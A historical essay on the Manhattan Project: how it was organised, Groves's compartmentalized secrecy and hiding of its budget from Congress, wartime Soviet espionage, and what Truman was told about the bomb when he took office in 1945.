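# Manhattan Project Secrecy and Who Decided to Use the Atomic Bomb

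## What was the Manhattan Project and who ran it?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian partners. It was named after the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army office that first ran it from New York. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, reports that about 130,000 people worked for the project at its peak and that it had cost some $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Many of those workers did not know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

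American crews dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. By Gosling's figures, the first killed about 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 by the end of the year; the second killed about 40,000 immediately and 70,000 by January 1946. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

### The two bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it into fragments, which fly apart with great energy and release more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, the critical mass, each round of splitting sets off a larger one. The designer therefore has to keep the material below the critical mass until detonation and then push it past that point very fast,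 because a reaction that starts too early blows the metal apart and produces only a weak explosion.

Two materials can fuel an atomic bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is an artificial element that forms when ordinary uranium sits in a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), and chemists can extract it afterward.

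The simpler design is the gun type, in which a propellant charge fires one piece of the material down a barrel into another. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at first planned guns for both materials. The uranium gun became Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944, before anyone had built a weapon from it, because plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that emits neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons would have started the reaction and melted the two pieces before they met. That left implosion, until then a low-priority fallback, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides until it is dense enough to go critical. An official report reproduced in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* describes about 13½ pounds of plutonium inside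 some 5,000 pounds of high explosive. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, used the implosion design.

Nobody set off a uranium bomb before Hiroshima. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), a single uranium bomb, Little Boy, needed all the purified uranium-235 then in existence, and the staff had tested every component short of a nuclear explosion. Alan Carr, the laboratory's historian, says they knew it would work. According to the laboratory's *Nuclear Age Begins 75 Years Ago*, they did not have the same confidence in the plutonium implosion bomb, and they were unwilling to drop much of the world's plutonium on enemy territory without knowing whether the design worked. They tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test they called Trinity.

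This difference affected when the bombs would be ready. Little Boy did not depend on the Trinity test, and once Trinity had succeeded, the project could produce plutonium bombs one after another. A telegram that reached Potsdam on 24 July, also among Wellerstein's documents, forecast one plutonium bomb for about 6 August, a second for about 24 August, perhaps three in September and, with luck, seven or more in December.

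### From a letter to an Army programme

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, then helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany was probably working on the subject. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000.

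Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, gave the work its political weight. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt to create a national committee for military research and put him in charge of it. A year later he was running a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reporting directly to the president. He doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war until he received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee in July 1941. Its scientists estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

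On 9 October 1941 Bush took these findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without further authorization. Bush sent him an American review that broadly agreed with the British one. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten note that said "OK" and advised Bush to keep the review in his own safe.

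The project now needed large factories, and in June 1942 Roosevelt gave the Army the job of building them. The Army's Corps of Engineers had the experience, and a military service could keep the work secret more easily than a civilian agency could. The first officer in charge was cautious and delayed buying a factory site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On 17 September the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project, and soon promoted him to brigadier general. Within two days of taking command, Groves had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and secured higher priority for the project in getting scarce materials.

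Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December 1942, after receiving a plan that Bush had set out two weeks earlier in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). Bush estimated the cost at around $400 million, less than a fifth of what the project eventually spent. He also saw a good chance that production would begin before or during the first half of 1945, which proved nearly right. Gosling calls the approval inevitable and argues that no single decision created the bomb project, since each commitment followed from the one before. "Inevitable" may be too strong, but earlier commitments certainly constrained the president's choice, because preparation of the Tennessee site was under way and Groves had already told the chemical company DuPont on 1 December to start designing and building.

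### The fear of a German bomb

The project's original motive was fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In his December 1942 report, Bush wrote that the Germans might be six months or a year ahead, though he conceded that almost no real information was available. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had by then concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built up an industrial effort.

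The Americans learned only slowly that Germany had no atomic weapons. Groves sent an intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, to Europe to look for German atomic work. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no such weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. Years later, in a passage reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he called the evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test. Final confirmation came only when the mission captured the German laboratories and their scientists at the end of the war. The original reason for the project had largely disappeared by the end of 1944 for the few who knew of Goudsmit's findings, and by the German surrender on 7 May 1945 at the latest for everyone else.

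Work did not slacken, because the project's leaders had been thinking about Japan for some time. According to the Military Policy Committee's *Minutes of Meetings*, its members discussed where to use the first bomb in the spring of 1943 and generally favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. They reasoned partly that if the bomb failed to explode, it would be hard to salvage from deep water, and the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn anything from it. The committee made no decision, but the discussion shows that its members could fear Germany as a rival without preferring it as a target. In August 1944 Groves and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, acknowledged that Germany might surrender by the following summer and that any bomb ready by then would probably be used on Japan.

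In April 1945 Groves wrote that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan", in a memorandum included in Burr's (2005) collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. The minutes partly support him, but not the word "always", since nobody had a Japanese target in mind when Einstein wrote to Roosevelt. Wellerstein, quoted by the museum, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. Some of the scientists who had joined to deter Germany never accepted the new purpose.

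### The chain of command

Roosevelt stood at the top until his death on 12 April 1945, when his vice president, Harry Truman, a former senator from Missouri, took his place. For broad policy Roosevelt relied from late 1941 on a Top Policy Group of five, whose members Smyth lists in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government released in August 1945:

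- Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945
- Henry Stimson, the secretary of war and so the civilian head of the Army
- George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff
- Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development
- James Conant, Harvard's president and Bush's closest colleague in the work

Smyth warns that papers from that early period often omit any mention of plutonium, or even of the bomb, for security reasons.

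The Military Policy Committee sat below the Top Policy Group from September 1942. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Groves. In his December 1942 report, Bush described its task as general charge of the development and manufacture of atomic bombs "and of the plans for their use as a weapon". The committee supervising construction was therefore also responsible, almost from the start, for planning the bomb's use. From May 1945 the Interim Committee, a mainly civilian group, also advised Stimson on the bomb's use and postwar policy.

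Groves had executive charge of the whole project and reported to Marshall and Stimson. He had two principal subordinates. Colonel Kenneth Nichols commanded the Manhattan District and handled the administration of the sites, and from February 1945 Brigadier General Thomas Farrell helped Groves plan military operations. Nichols later called Groves "the biggest S.O.B. I have ever worked for" but said he would choose him as his boss again. Under a rule known as compartmentalization, Groves limited most people's knowledge to what their own tasks required, and few besides him knew about the whole project. By the spring of 1945 he was also overseeing the group that recommended which Japanese cities to bomb.

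Secrecy strengthened Groves's position. Gosling points out that it let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics, and that Groves could count on money as long as the White House backed him. Gosling calls this a blessing in disguise, and it plainly helped the project build quickly.

### The sites

The laboratory at Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico, designed and built the bombs. Its director was J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley. He had little administrative experience, left-wing sympathies and no Nobel Prize, but he proved very good at the job. Researchers began to arrive in March 1943. Oppenheimer had asked for a laboratory where scientists could talk freely among themselves behind a guarded fence, and Groves had agreed.

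Oak Ridge, on the Tennessee land that Groves had hurried to acquire, produced the uranium-235. Engineers there tried separating it from ordinary uranium with giant magnets, porous barriers and heat. No single method produced enough, so they eventually fed the output of one plant into the next. The town, which did not exist in 1942, had 75,000 inhabitants by September 1945.

Hanford, in the dry country along the Columbia River in Washington State, produced the plutonium. DuPont built three large reactors there and concrete chemical plants 800 feet long, where operators worked by remote control behind thick shielding. The first Hanford plutonium reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945.

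The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, predated all of these. The physicist Arthur Compton directed it, and on 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction there, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field. The Met Lab designed the Hanford reactors, and its chemists worked out how to extract plutonium. Once the factories were under construction, its role shrank and its scientists worked mainly as consultants to DuPont. Most of the organised dissent about using the bomb later came from Chicago.

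British scientists worked at several of the sites under the Quebec Agreement, a secret accord of August 1943. The agreement also barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

### The events of 1945

Most of the dates below come from Gosling's chronology. The dates for the Target Committee, the group under Groves that recommended target cities, come from Burr. The British entry comes from the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which supervised the Quebec Agreement. The entries on Kyoto and the American exchanges of 10 August come from Wellerstein.

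| Date (1945) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Roosevelt dies; Truman becomes president |
| 25 April | Stimson and Groves give Truman his first full briefing on the bomb |
| Late April | The Target Committee holds its first meeting |
| 7 May | Germany surrenders |
| 10–11 May | The Target Committee meets again |
| 28 May | The Target Committee holds its third meeting |
| 31 May–1 June | The Interim Committee discusses the bomb's use |
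| 6 June | Stimson reports the Interim Committee's recommendations to Truman |
| June | Met Lab scientists issue the Franck Report, which proposes a demonstration |
| 21 June | The Interim Committee rejects a demonstration |
| 4 July | Britain records its consent to the bomb's use against Japan |
| 16 July | Los Alamos scientists explode the Trinity device |
| 17 July | The Potsdam Conference of Truman, Churchill and Stalin opens |
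| 21 July | Groves's full report on Trinity reaches Stimson and Truman |
| 24 July | Stimson and Truman agree again to keep Kyoto off the target list |
| 24 July | Truman tells Stalin that the United States has a powerful new weapon |
| 25 July | General Thomas Handy, acting chief of staff, sends the strike order to General Carl Spaatz, the air commander |
| 26 July | The Potsdam Declaration demands Japan's surrender |
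| 6 August | A US bomber drops Little Boy on Hiroshima |
| 8 August | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 9 August | A US bomber drops Fat Man on Nagasaki |
| 10 August | Japan offers to surrender if the emperor keeps his position |
| 10 August | Marshall tells Groves that the next bomb needs the president's express authority |
| 10 August | Truman tells his cabinet that he has ordered a stop to atomic bombing |
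| 11 August | The United States replies to the Japanese offer |
| 14 August | Japan surrenders |

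## How did Groves keep the project secret, and from whom?

The project's secrecy began before Groves took charge. In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, and most agreed after war broke out. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, dates compartmentalization to June 1940, when the uranium work came under Vannevar Bush's first committee, which had adopted the Army's and Navy's security rules. In *Roosevelt’s letter to Groves*, the president wrote that he wanted the work "even more drastically guarded than other highly secret war developments". Groves extended compartmentalization, which had mostly applied to laboratories, to factories, suppliers and the rest of the government.

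### How the rule worked

The Manhattan District told people only what their jobs required. Where possible, managers also put employees into small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work. Groves held that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", and he applied this to officers, members of Congress and the executive branch.

The Army divided up plant blueprints so that no recipient could tell much about the whole. It told firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and it had plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers so that no supplier could easily guess what the materials were for. Security officers also assigned code names, such as Site Y for Los Alamos, 94 for plutonium, and A. H. Comas for Arthur Compton.

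Each employee went through a background check, signed a pledge of silence and wore a badge that showed his level of clearance. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, and senior scientists, who generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, wore white ones. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission. At Los Alamos, censors inspected every incoming and outgoing letter. Security officers questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he liked to send his wife and asked him to stop.

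Groves did most of his business by telephone or face to face because, as he explained in an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, anything on paper "became a security hazard". He admitted that this later left him short of papers of his own. He also forbade diaries. In the museum's *Robert S. Norris's Interview (2002)*, Norris, Groves's biographer, says that Groves found out that Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont was keeping one and ordered him to stop. Greenewalt's diary, now in a Delaware museum, breaks off suddenly.

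To enforce all this, Groves built his own security service. Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, ran counterintelligence for the project from an office in the Pentagon. He officially belonged to Army intelligence but in practice answered to Groves. Lansdale had each regional Army command pick an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the officer's own general. When the War Department decided to hand counterintelligence work to the regional commands from January 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District to avoid losing it. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers to watch suspects, and also followed the physicist Leo Szilard.

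The press was harder to control because the government could only ask for silence. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, heavy water or a list of elements that included uranium. Groves had resisted the idea because the request itself would reveal the government's interest in atoms to every newsroom in the country. In a passage from his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he says that the list included decoy words to hide its real purpose, and that he came to think the request "absolutely essential".

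Security staff eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print social notes and other local news, because a total blackout would have made the neighbours curious, but they tried to keep Los Alamos out of print altogether. Late in 1943, several Tennessee papers still quoted a state official as saying that Oak Ridge was secretly producing "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war", and a *Washington Post* columnist announced that Senator Harry Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State. The censors had both items withdrawn before they spread far.

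### One batch of plutonium

An operator who helped extract the plutonium that left Hanford in the spring of 1945 knew his own controls and something of the work around him but, like most workers, probably didn't know exactly what the plant made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, officials went further and gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

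The drivers who carried the plutonium knew even less. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Norris’ Interview (2013)*, Norris describes how a convoy from Hanford met one from Los Alamos outside Salt Lake City and handed over the plutonium. The Hanford drivers did not know where it was going, and the Los Alamos drivers did not know where it had come from.

A senior physicist at the Met Lab in Chicago knew that this plutonium was meant for a bomb, and his laboratory had designed the reactors that made it. Officially, he knew little more. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The two laboratories could share only information that would help the work at both places, and could not discuss the production reactors, military weapons or the schedule. The agreement named the people who could take part, and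 the most sensitive information could be shared only when Oppenheimer or a particular group leader visited Chicago. The physicist in Chicago therefore had no authorised way to learn how the bomb would work or when it would be ready, though he may well have heard something. Szilard, who worked there, said that "significant matters gradually leak through anyway".

Groves knew what the batch was, roughly how much more Hanford would produce and when, and how Los Alamos would use it. He was also planning where to drop the bomb. In another passage of the memoir, reprinted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025), he recalls that he was at first responsible only for building and running the plants. He later took on research and eventually the choice of targets, subject to approval by Marshall and Stimson.

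The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Groves the only person who knew about the entire project. Bush, Conant and Stimson could reasonably have disputed this, but much of what Groves's superiors knew had come through him. He used his own agents' reports to brief the Military Policy Committee and the Top Policy Group on intelligence. He wrote Marshall memoranda of a page or less, often after three or four drafts, and in the museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* he says that he avoided words Marshall might not understand, such as "fission". This saved Marshall time during the war, but it also meant that he saw the project largely through Groves's summaries.

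### The exception at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer made full use of the free discussion that Groves had allowed him. A group leader could release specific information to anyone whose work would benefit from it, and a division leader could recommend that someone with the right clearance be given general access. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its progress and unsolved problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

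This freedom did not extend beyond Los Alamos. Within weeks of the June 1943 agreement, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were worrying that the laboratory had too little contact with the other sites. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, had already left after a month there, saying that the security policy amounted to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back".

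### Groves's reasons

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, partly because the news might have led the Germans to work faster or send saboteurs. They also wanted the first bomb to come as a complete surprise, which Groves later described as the major purpose of the secrecy. He said he had also intended, almost from the start, to keep the work from the Soviet Union, an ally, and in general from every other country, because American taxpayers had paid for it and he had no right to give it away. British officials found that the Americans used compartmentalization as a convenient excuse to withhold information from them as well.

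His other reason for the rule was that it helped him manage people. It "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting", he wrote. The project existed to make a product, and he did not want scientists using it to satisfy their curiosity. The rule would have appealed to him for this reason even if there had been no spies. None of his reasons concerned who should discuss the use of the bomb, but a rule that kept each person to his own task left few people in a position to raise the question, whether or not Groves intended that.

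### Congress and the money

The cost was hard to hide because it kept growing. When Groves took over in September 1942, nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million, according to his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025). Three months later, Bush estimated the cost at $400 million. By early 1944, the project's leaders thought they would need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year alone. The project eventually cost about $2.2 billion.

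Norris says that Bush brought in the Army partly because a large appropriation would be easier to hide in a growing war budget. At first the project drew on money that Congress had already voted under the heading "Engineer Service-Army", so its leaders did not have to explain it to Congress. The 1944 estimate was too large for that. On Roosevelt's instructions, Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, on 18 February 1944 and told him and the two party leaders in the House what the money was for. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush described the bomb's likely power, and Marshall explained how it might help to win the war. In June four senators were told much the same. All seven promised their support, and the House leaders agreed to steer the appropriation through committee without revealing its purpose.

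Nearly everyone else in Congress voted without knowing about the project. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that the leaders passed $800 million this way and that seven or eight lawmakers knew. It also retells Rayburn's story of finding one of them talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism to keep the story out of print.

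Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to satisfy. The War Department had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943. In February 1945 he came back with rumours of extravagance and waste and wanted to see the plants before he approved more money. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, met him and two colleagues, with Groves present. In his report to Stimson, Patterson (1945) wrote that he had told the congressmen that he "did not know the nature" of the project, only that it was the department's most secret and most important one. He also scolded Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. If Patterson was telling the truth, Stimson's deputy was defending a programme whose purpose he did not know, though Groves, several levels below him, did.

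Stimson then summoned Groves, and they spent most of an afternoon working out how to handle Engel. When Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy suggested a different wording for a letter, Stimson lost his temper and sent him out of the room, on the ground that Groves, unlike Bundy, knew Congress. Engel finally agreed not to object on the House floor, in return for a promised visit to some of the outlying installations. In May 1945 he and four other committee members spent two days at Oak Ridge, with Groves and Nichols as guides, and went home convinced that the money had been well spent. No senators inspected a site until after Japan's defeat.

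### Did secrecy speed the work?

The way Groves built the plants supports Gosling's view that secrecy helped. He froze their designs while research on three unproven processes continued, although everyone knew that later findings would force changes. He also skipped pilot plants. These choices led to repeated shutdowns and repairs during trial runs, which a congressman like Engel could have raised in months of hearings if the programme had been open. DuPont asked few questions as well. According to Norris, its executive committee agreed to the plutonium work without really knowing what it involved.

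Groves was willing to put the project's needs ahead of secrecy, and he said that speed was paramount. When Army investigators reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, Groves ordered his clearance the next month "irrespective of the information" against him, because the project could not do without him. Groves had read the original interviews himself because, he explained in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a security officer could not know the significance of many things in the project.

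Many of the scientists thought that compartmentalization had slowed their work. Szilard told a committee of Congress after the war that it had kept Americans from realising that they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and that without it "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". He may have been right, but Groves was not mainly responsible. Bush was persuaded in 1941 that enough uranium-235 could be made, so most of the delay would have come before the Army took over. James Franck, a German-born physicist at the Met Lab, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had had to be unrelenting, but said that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

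In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) considers the dispute from Groves's point of view. He remarks that histories of the project have made much of the scientists' brilliance, and argues that Groves saw their work as crucial but as only one of many components. If that is right, a delay in a laboratory did not always delay the bomb, which also had to wait for the factories, and some of the scientists' complaints can be discounted. But it also raises a concern about the policy itself, because a man who regards physicists as one component among many has little reason to tell them about the rest of the project or to ask them what it is for. Secrecy probably sped the project up more than it slowed it down, though this cannot be tested. It saved Groves from fights over money that could have stopped construction, and the harm to research, though real, did not stop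 the project from producing two kinds of bomb in under three years.

### The spies

As far as anyone could tell, the project stayed secret from Germany and Japan. Investigators found no Axis espionage during the war and no confirmed enemy sabotage.

Groves did not keep the project secret from the Soviet Union. In October 1942, a few weeks after he took command, a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory to keep his job there to learn about the secret work. He and others passed information through the party to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. American agents found out in early 1943. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. In 1944 another Berkeley scientist told Soviet officials about the reactor process and the arrival of British scientists.

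A Soviet agent trained as an engineer also recruited several people at the Met Lab. By the time the FBI noticed him in April 1944, he had sent a good deal of technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. One of his contacts, a reserve officer, had by then gone on active duty in northern Canada with secret papers in his luggage. Security officers seized the papers and had him transferred to the Pacific.

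The worst losses were at Los Alamos, and the project's agents detected none of them during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, learned much of the bomb's technology there and passed it to the Soviets. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the laboratory, supplied information to the spy ring around his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Compartmentalization may well have limited what a spy in Berkeley or Chicago could give away, since he could steal only his own laboratory's secrets, but it offered much less protection at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Oppenheimer's colloquium probably doesn't explain Greenglass's leaks, because he was a machinist and the compromise with Groves should have kept him out of it.

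Secrecy could also give the project away. According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric, told a postwar hearing that the military had refused in June 1945 to let American and British atomic scientists attend a meeting in Moscow. He said this alone should have alerted the Russians. But the Russians already knew of the project. That same month Fuchs was giving them what he knew of the bomb's design, while most members of Congress still did not know about the bomb.

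## What was Truman told when he became president?

Truman came across the Manhattan Project two years before anyone explained it to him. The Senate created a committee on waste and profiteering in war production on 1 March 1941, and Truman, then a senator, chaired it until 1944, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Some of the project's money came from an Army account called "Expediting Production", and the Nuclear Museum reports that Truman noticed millions of dollars going into it without explanation.

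On 17 June 1943 Stimson telephoned Truman. A member of Truman's committee staff had written to ask about a plant at Pasco, the town near the Hanford site. According to the transcript in Stoff's documentary history *Manhattan Project* (1991), Stimson called the plant "part of a very important secret development" and said that only "two or three men in the whole world" knew about it. That was untrue, since Roosevelt's Top Policy Group alone had five members. Truman said the committee had heard that machinery was going from an unused plant in Minneapolis to the one at Pasco and couldn't understand why. When Stimson assured him that the Pasco plant had "a unique purpose", Truman replied, "You don't need to tell me anything else."

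The committee may have remained interested after the call, because later that year a *Washington Post* columnist was predicting an investigation. Some twenty years later, in an interview for a television documentary, Groves said that Truman had asked to send in his investigators and "we had told him no" (*Groves interview Fred Freed*, Freed and Groves, 1963).

### How much did he already know?

Truman wrote in his *Memoirs* (1955) that some of the highest officials in Washington, himself included, "had not the slightest idea of what was going on". He said he learned of the bomb only when Stimson gave him "the full story" after Roosevelt's death.

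D. M. Giangreco, a former editor of the US Army's *Military Review*, disputes this in *Truman and the Bomb* (Giangreco, 2023). He argues that the 1943 telephone call disproves Truman's claim, according to Publishers Weekly's review. According to the publisher's summary on Issuu, he also relies on Truman's "carefully worded letters to a Senate colleague" and on correspondence between Army officers assigned to the committee. The Shepherd Express reviewer was convinced that Truman "knew more than he let on".

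The telephone call doesn't prove that Truman knew about the bomb. Stimson told him that the plant was secret, important and unique, but did not mention a bomb, an explosive or atoms, and Truman twice told Stimson that he needed to hear no more. The call does show that "not the slightest idea" is too strong, because Truman knew by the summer of 1943 that the Army was building something extraordinary in Washington State. The letters may be better evidence, since Truman wrote them himself, but he could have heard talk of a secret weapon without learning what it was, how close it was to being ready or what the Army meant to do with it.

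Other documents support the usual story. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), which Groves wrote for Truman's first full briefing, lists the seven members of Congress whom Roosevelt had allowed the War Department to inform, and Truman is not among them. Groves also remembered that he, Stimson and probably Marshall felt awkward about facing the new president, because he might complain that they had kept him out. They would have had less reason to worry if they had thought he already knew. Wellerstein also accepts the usual view, according to a summary of his account in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025). Giangreco is probably right that Truman exaggerated his ignorance, but there is little sign that he knew anything that would have prepared him to judge the plan he inherited.

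Nobody briefed Truman on the project during his three months as vice president, although Roosevelt was visibly ill. The previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the Top Policy Group, and Groves noted in his paper that the new secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, had learned of "the general situation" soon after taking office.

### The first hints

When Roosevelt died on 12 April, Truman took the oath at the White House and held a short cabinet meeting. Stimson waited for the others to leave, then told Truman that a project was under way to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power, according to *Day 34 book excerpt American Arsenal* (2015).

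The next day Truman heard about it again from James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice who had recently left Roosevelt's administration and whom Truman would soon make secretary of state. Byrnes told him "with great solemnity" of an explosive "great enough to destroy the whole world". *Activation*, a popular history, quotes him as adding that it might let the United States "dictate our own terms at the end of the war". After two days, Truman still had no dates, numbers or plans.

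The White House probably had no file on the bomb for Truman to read, because Stimson and Marshall had delivered the project's reports to Roosevelt by hand and then returned them to Groves, who kept the only set.

Nearly two weeks later, on 24 April, Stimson asked Truman for a talk "as soon as possible on a highly secret matter" in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (Stimson, 1945). He explained that he had not raised it again since the first evening because of the pressure Truman was under. He now thought it urgent because it affected American foreign relations. He did not mention the war with Japan. Truman saw him the next day.

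### The meeting of 25 April

Groves had begun writing a report for the new president within fifteen minutes of hearing that Roosevelt was dead. He and Stimson presented it to Truman. Marshall stayed away because he thought reporters would be curious if all three men turned up at the White House. For the same reason, Groves went in by the back door and waited in the office of Grace Tully, Roosevelt's secretary, until Stimson was with the president. When Stimson started to introduce him, Truman said he had known Groves since 1936.

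The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein. Truman had 23 pages from Groves and three from Stimson to read, which left less than two minutes a page even if nobody spoke. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone digesting so much unfamiliar material in that time. Groves recalled in the interview with Freed that Truman also kept stopping to say, "I don't like to read papers," and that Stimson answered that they could not put it more concisely because "this is a big project".

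The outline of the meeting is well established. Burr's collection includes a memorandum that Groves wrote the same day and Stimson's diary entry. The remark about papers is less certain. Wellerstein recommends "a heavy dose of skepticism" toward the interview, because Groves gave it long afterwards, had already reworked the story for his memoirs and was keen to justify himself. Groves plainly misremembered one point when he told Freed that the report covered relations with the British in four or five lines. He had written a full section on them, with five numbered terms of the Quebec Agreement and the names of the members of the committee that supervised it.

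The remark may still be true, because it doesn't help Groves's case. He insisted in the same interview that Truman alone decided to drop the bomb, yet the remark has Truman grumbling through his first full account of the weapon. Groves's recollection that Truman thought the work sound and saw "no reason to make any changes" calls for more caution, since it suited him so well.

### The two papers

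Groves's paper, dated 23 April, reads like a progress report. He explained fission, the methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and the two bomb designs. He expected the first gun-type bomb, with the force of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, to be ready about 1 August without a full-scale test, and a second before the end of the year. His scientists had not solved all the problems with the implosion bomb, which he expected to yield only 4,000 to 6,000 tons. If they made the progress he expected, the Army could drop one every ten days from late August. Groves wrote that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." An air unit had trained for the job, and its first members were about to leave for their overseas base.

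Several pages later, Truman could read that Germany no longer seemed able to use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan, as far as anyone knew, had no prospect of making one. The project had therefore lost its original purpose. Groves did not connect this with his plan of operations, and a hurried reader might also have missed the connection.

He also reported that Soviet agents had been trying since early 1943 to learn about the project, that the United States and Britain were buying up uranium from the Belgian Congo, and that the Quebec Agreement required British consent before the bomb could be used. The project had spent almost $1.5 billion by the end of March and might need $2.8 billion by the middle of 1946. Truman had made his name investigating war spending, but Wellerstein notes that he "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent", to Groves's relief.

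Groves named no cities, gave no estimate of how many people a bomb would kill, and mentioned no alternative to dropping it.

*Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945) was about the world after the war and never mentioned Japan. Stimson began by predicting that within four months the United States would probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history". He argued that only the United States could build the bomb for some years, but that this would not last indefinitely, because scientists in many countries knew parts of the process and would probably find cheaper methods. A small nation, or even a group, might then build one in secret and use it without warning against a much larger country, and modern civilization "might be completely destroyed". He thought no existing system of control would be adequate, and that a new one would need more thorough inspections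 than any government had yet considered. He therefore considered whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, a primary question of foreign policy. Bush and Conant had raised similar worries with Stimson in September 1944, in a memorandum that Burr also includes.

Near the end of his paper, Groves warned that atomic energy, if misused, could lead civilisation "to annihilation". His remedy was for the United States to keep its lead, work with Britain and control the world's uranium and thorium, whereas Stimson doubted that any lead would last.

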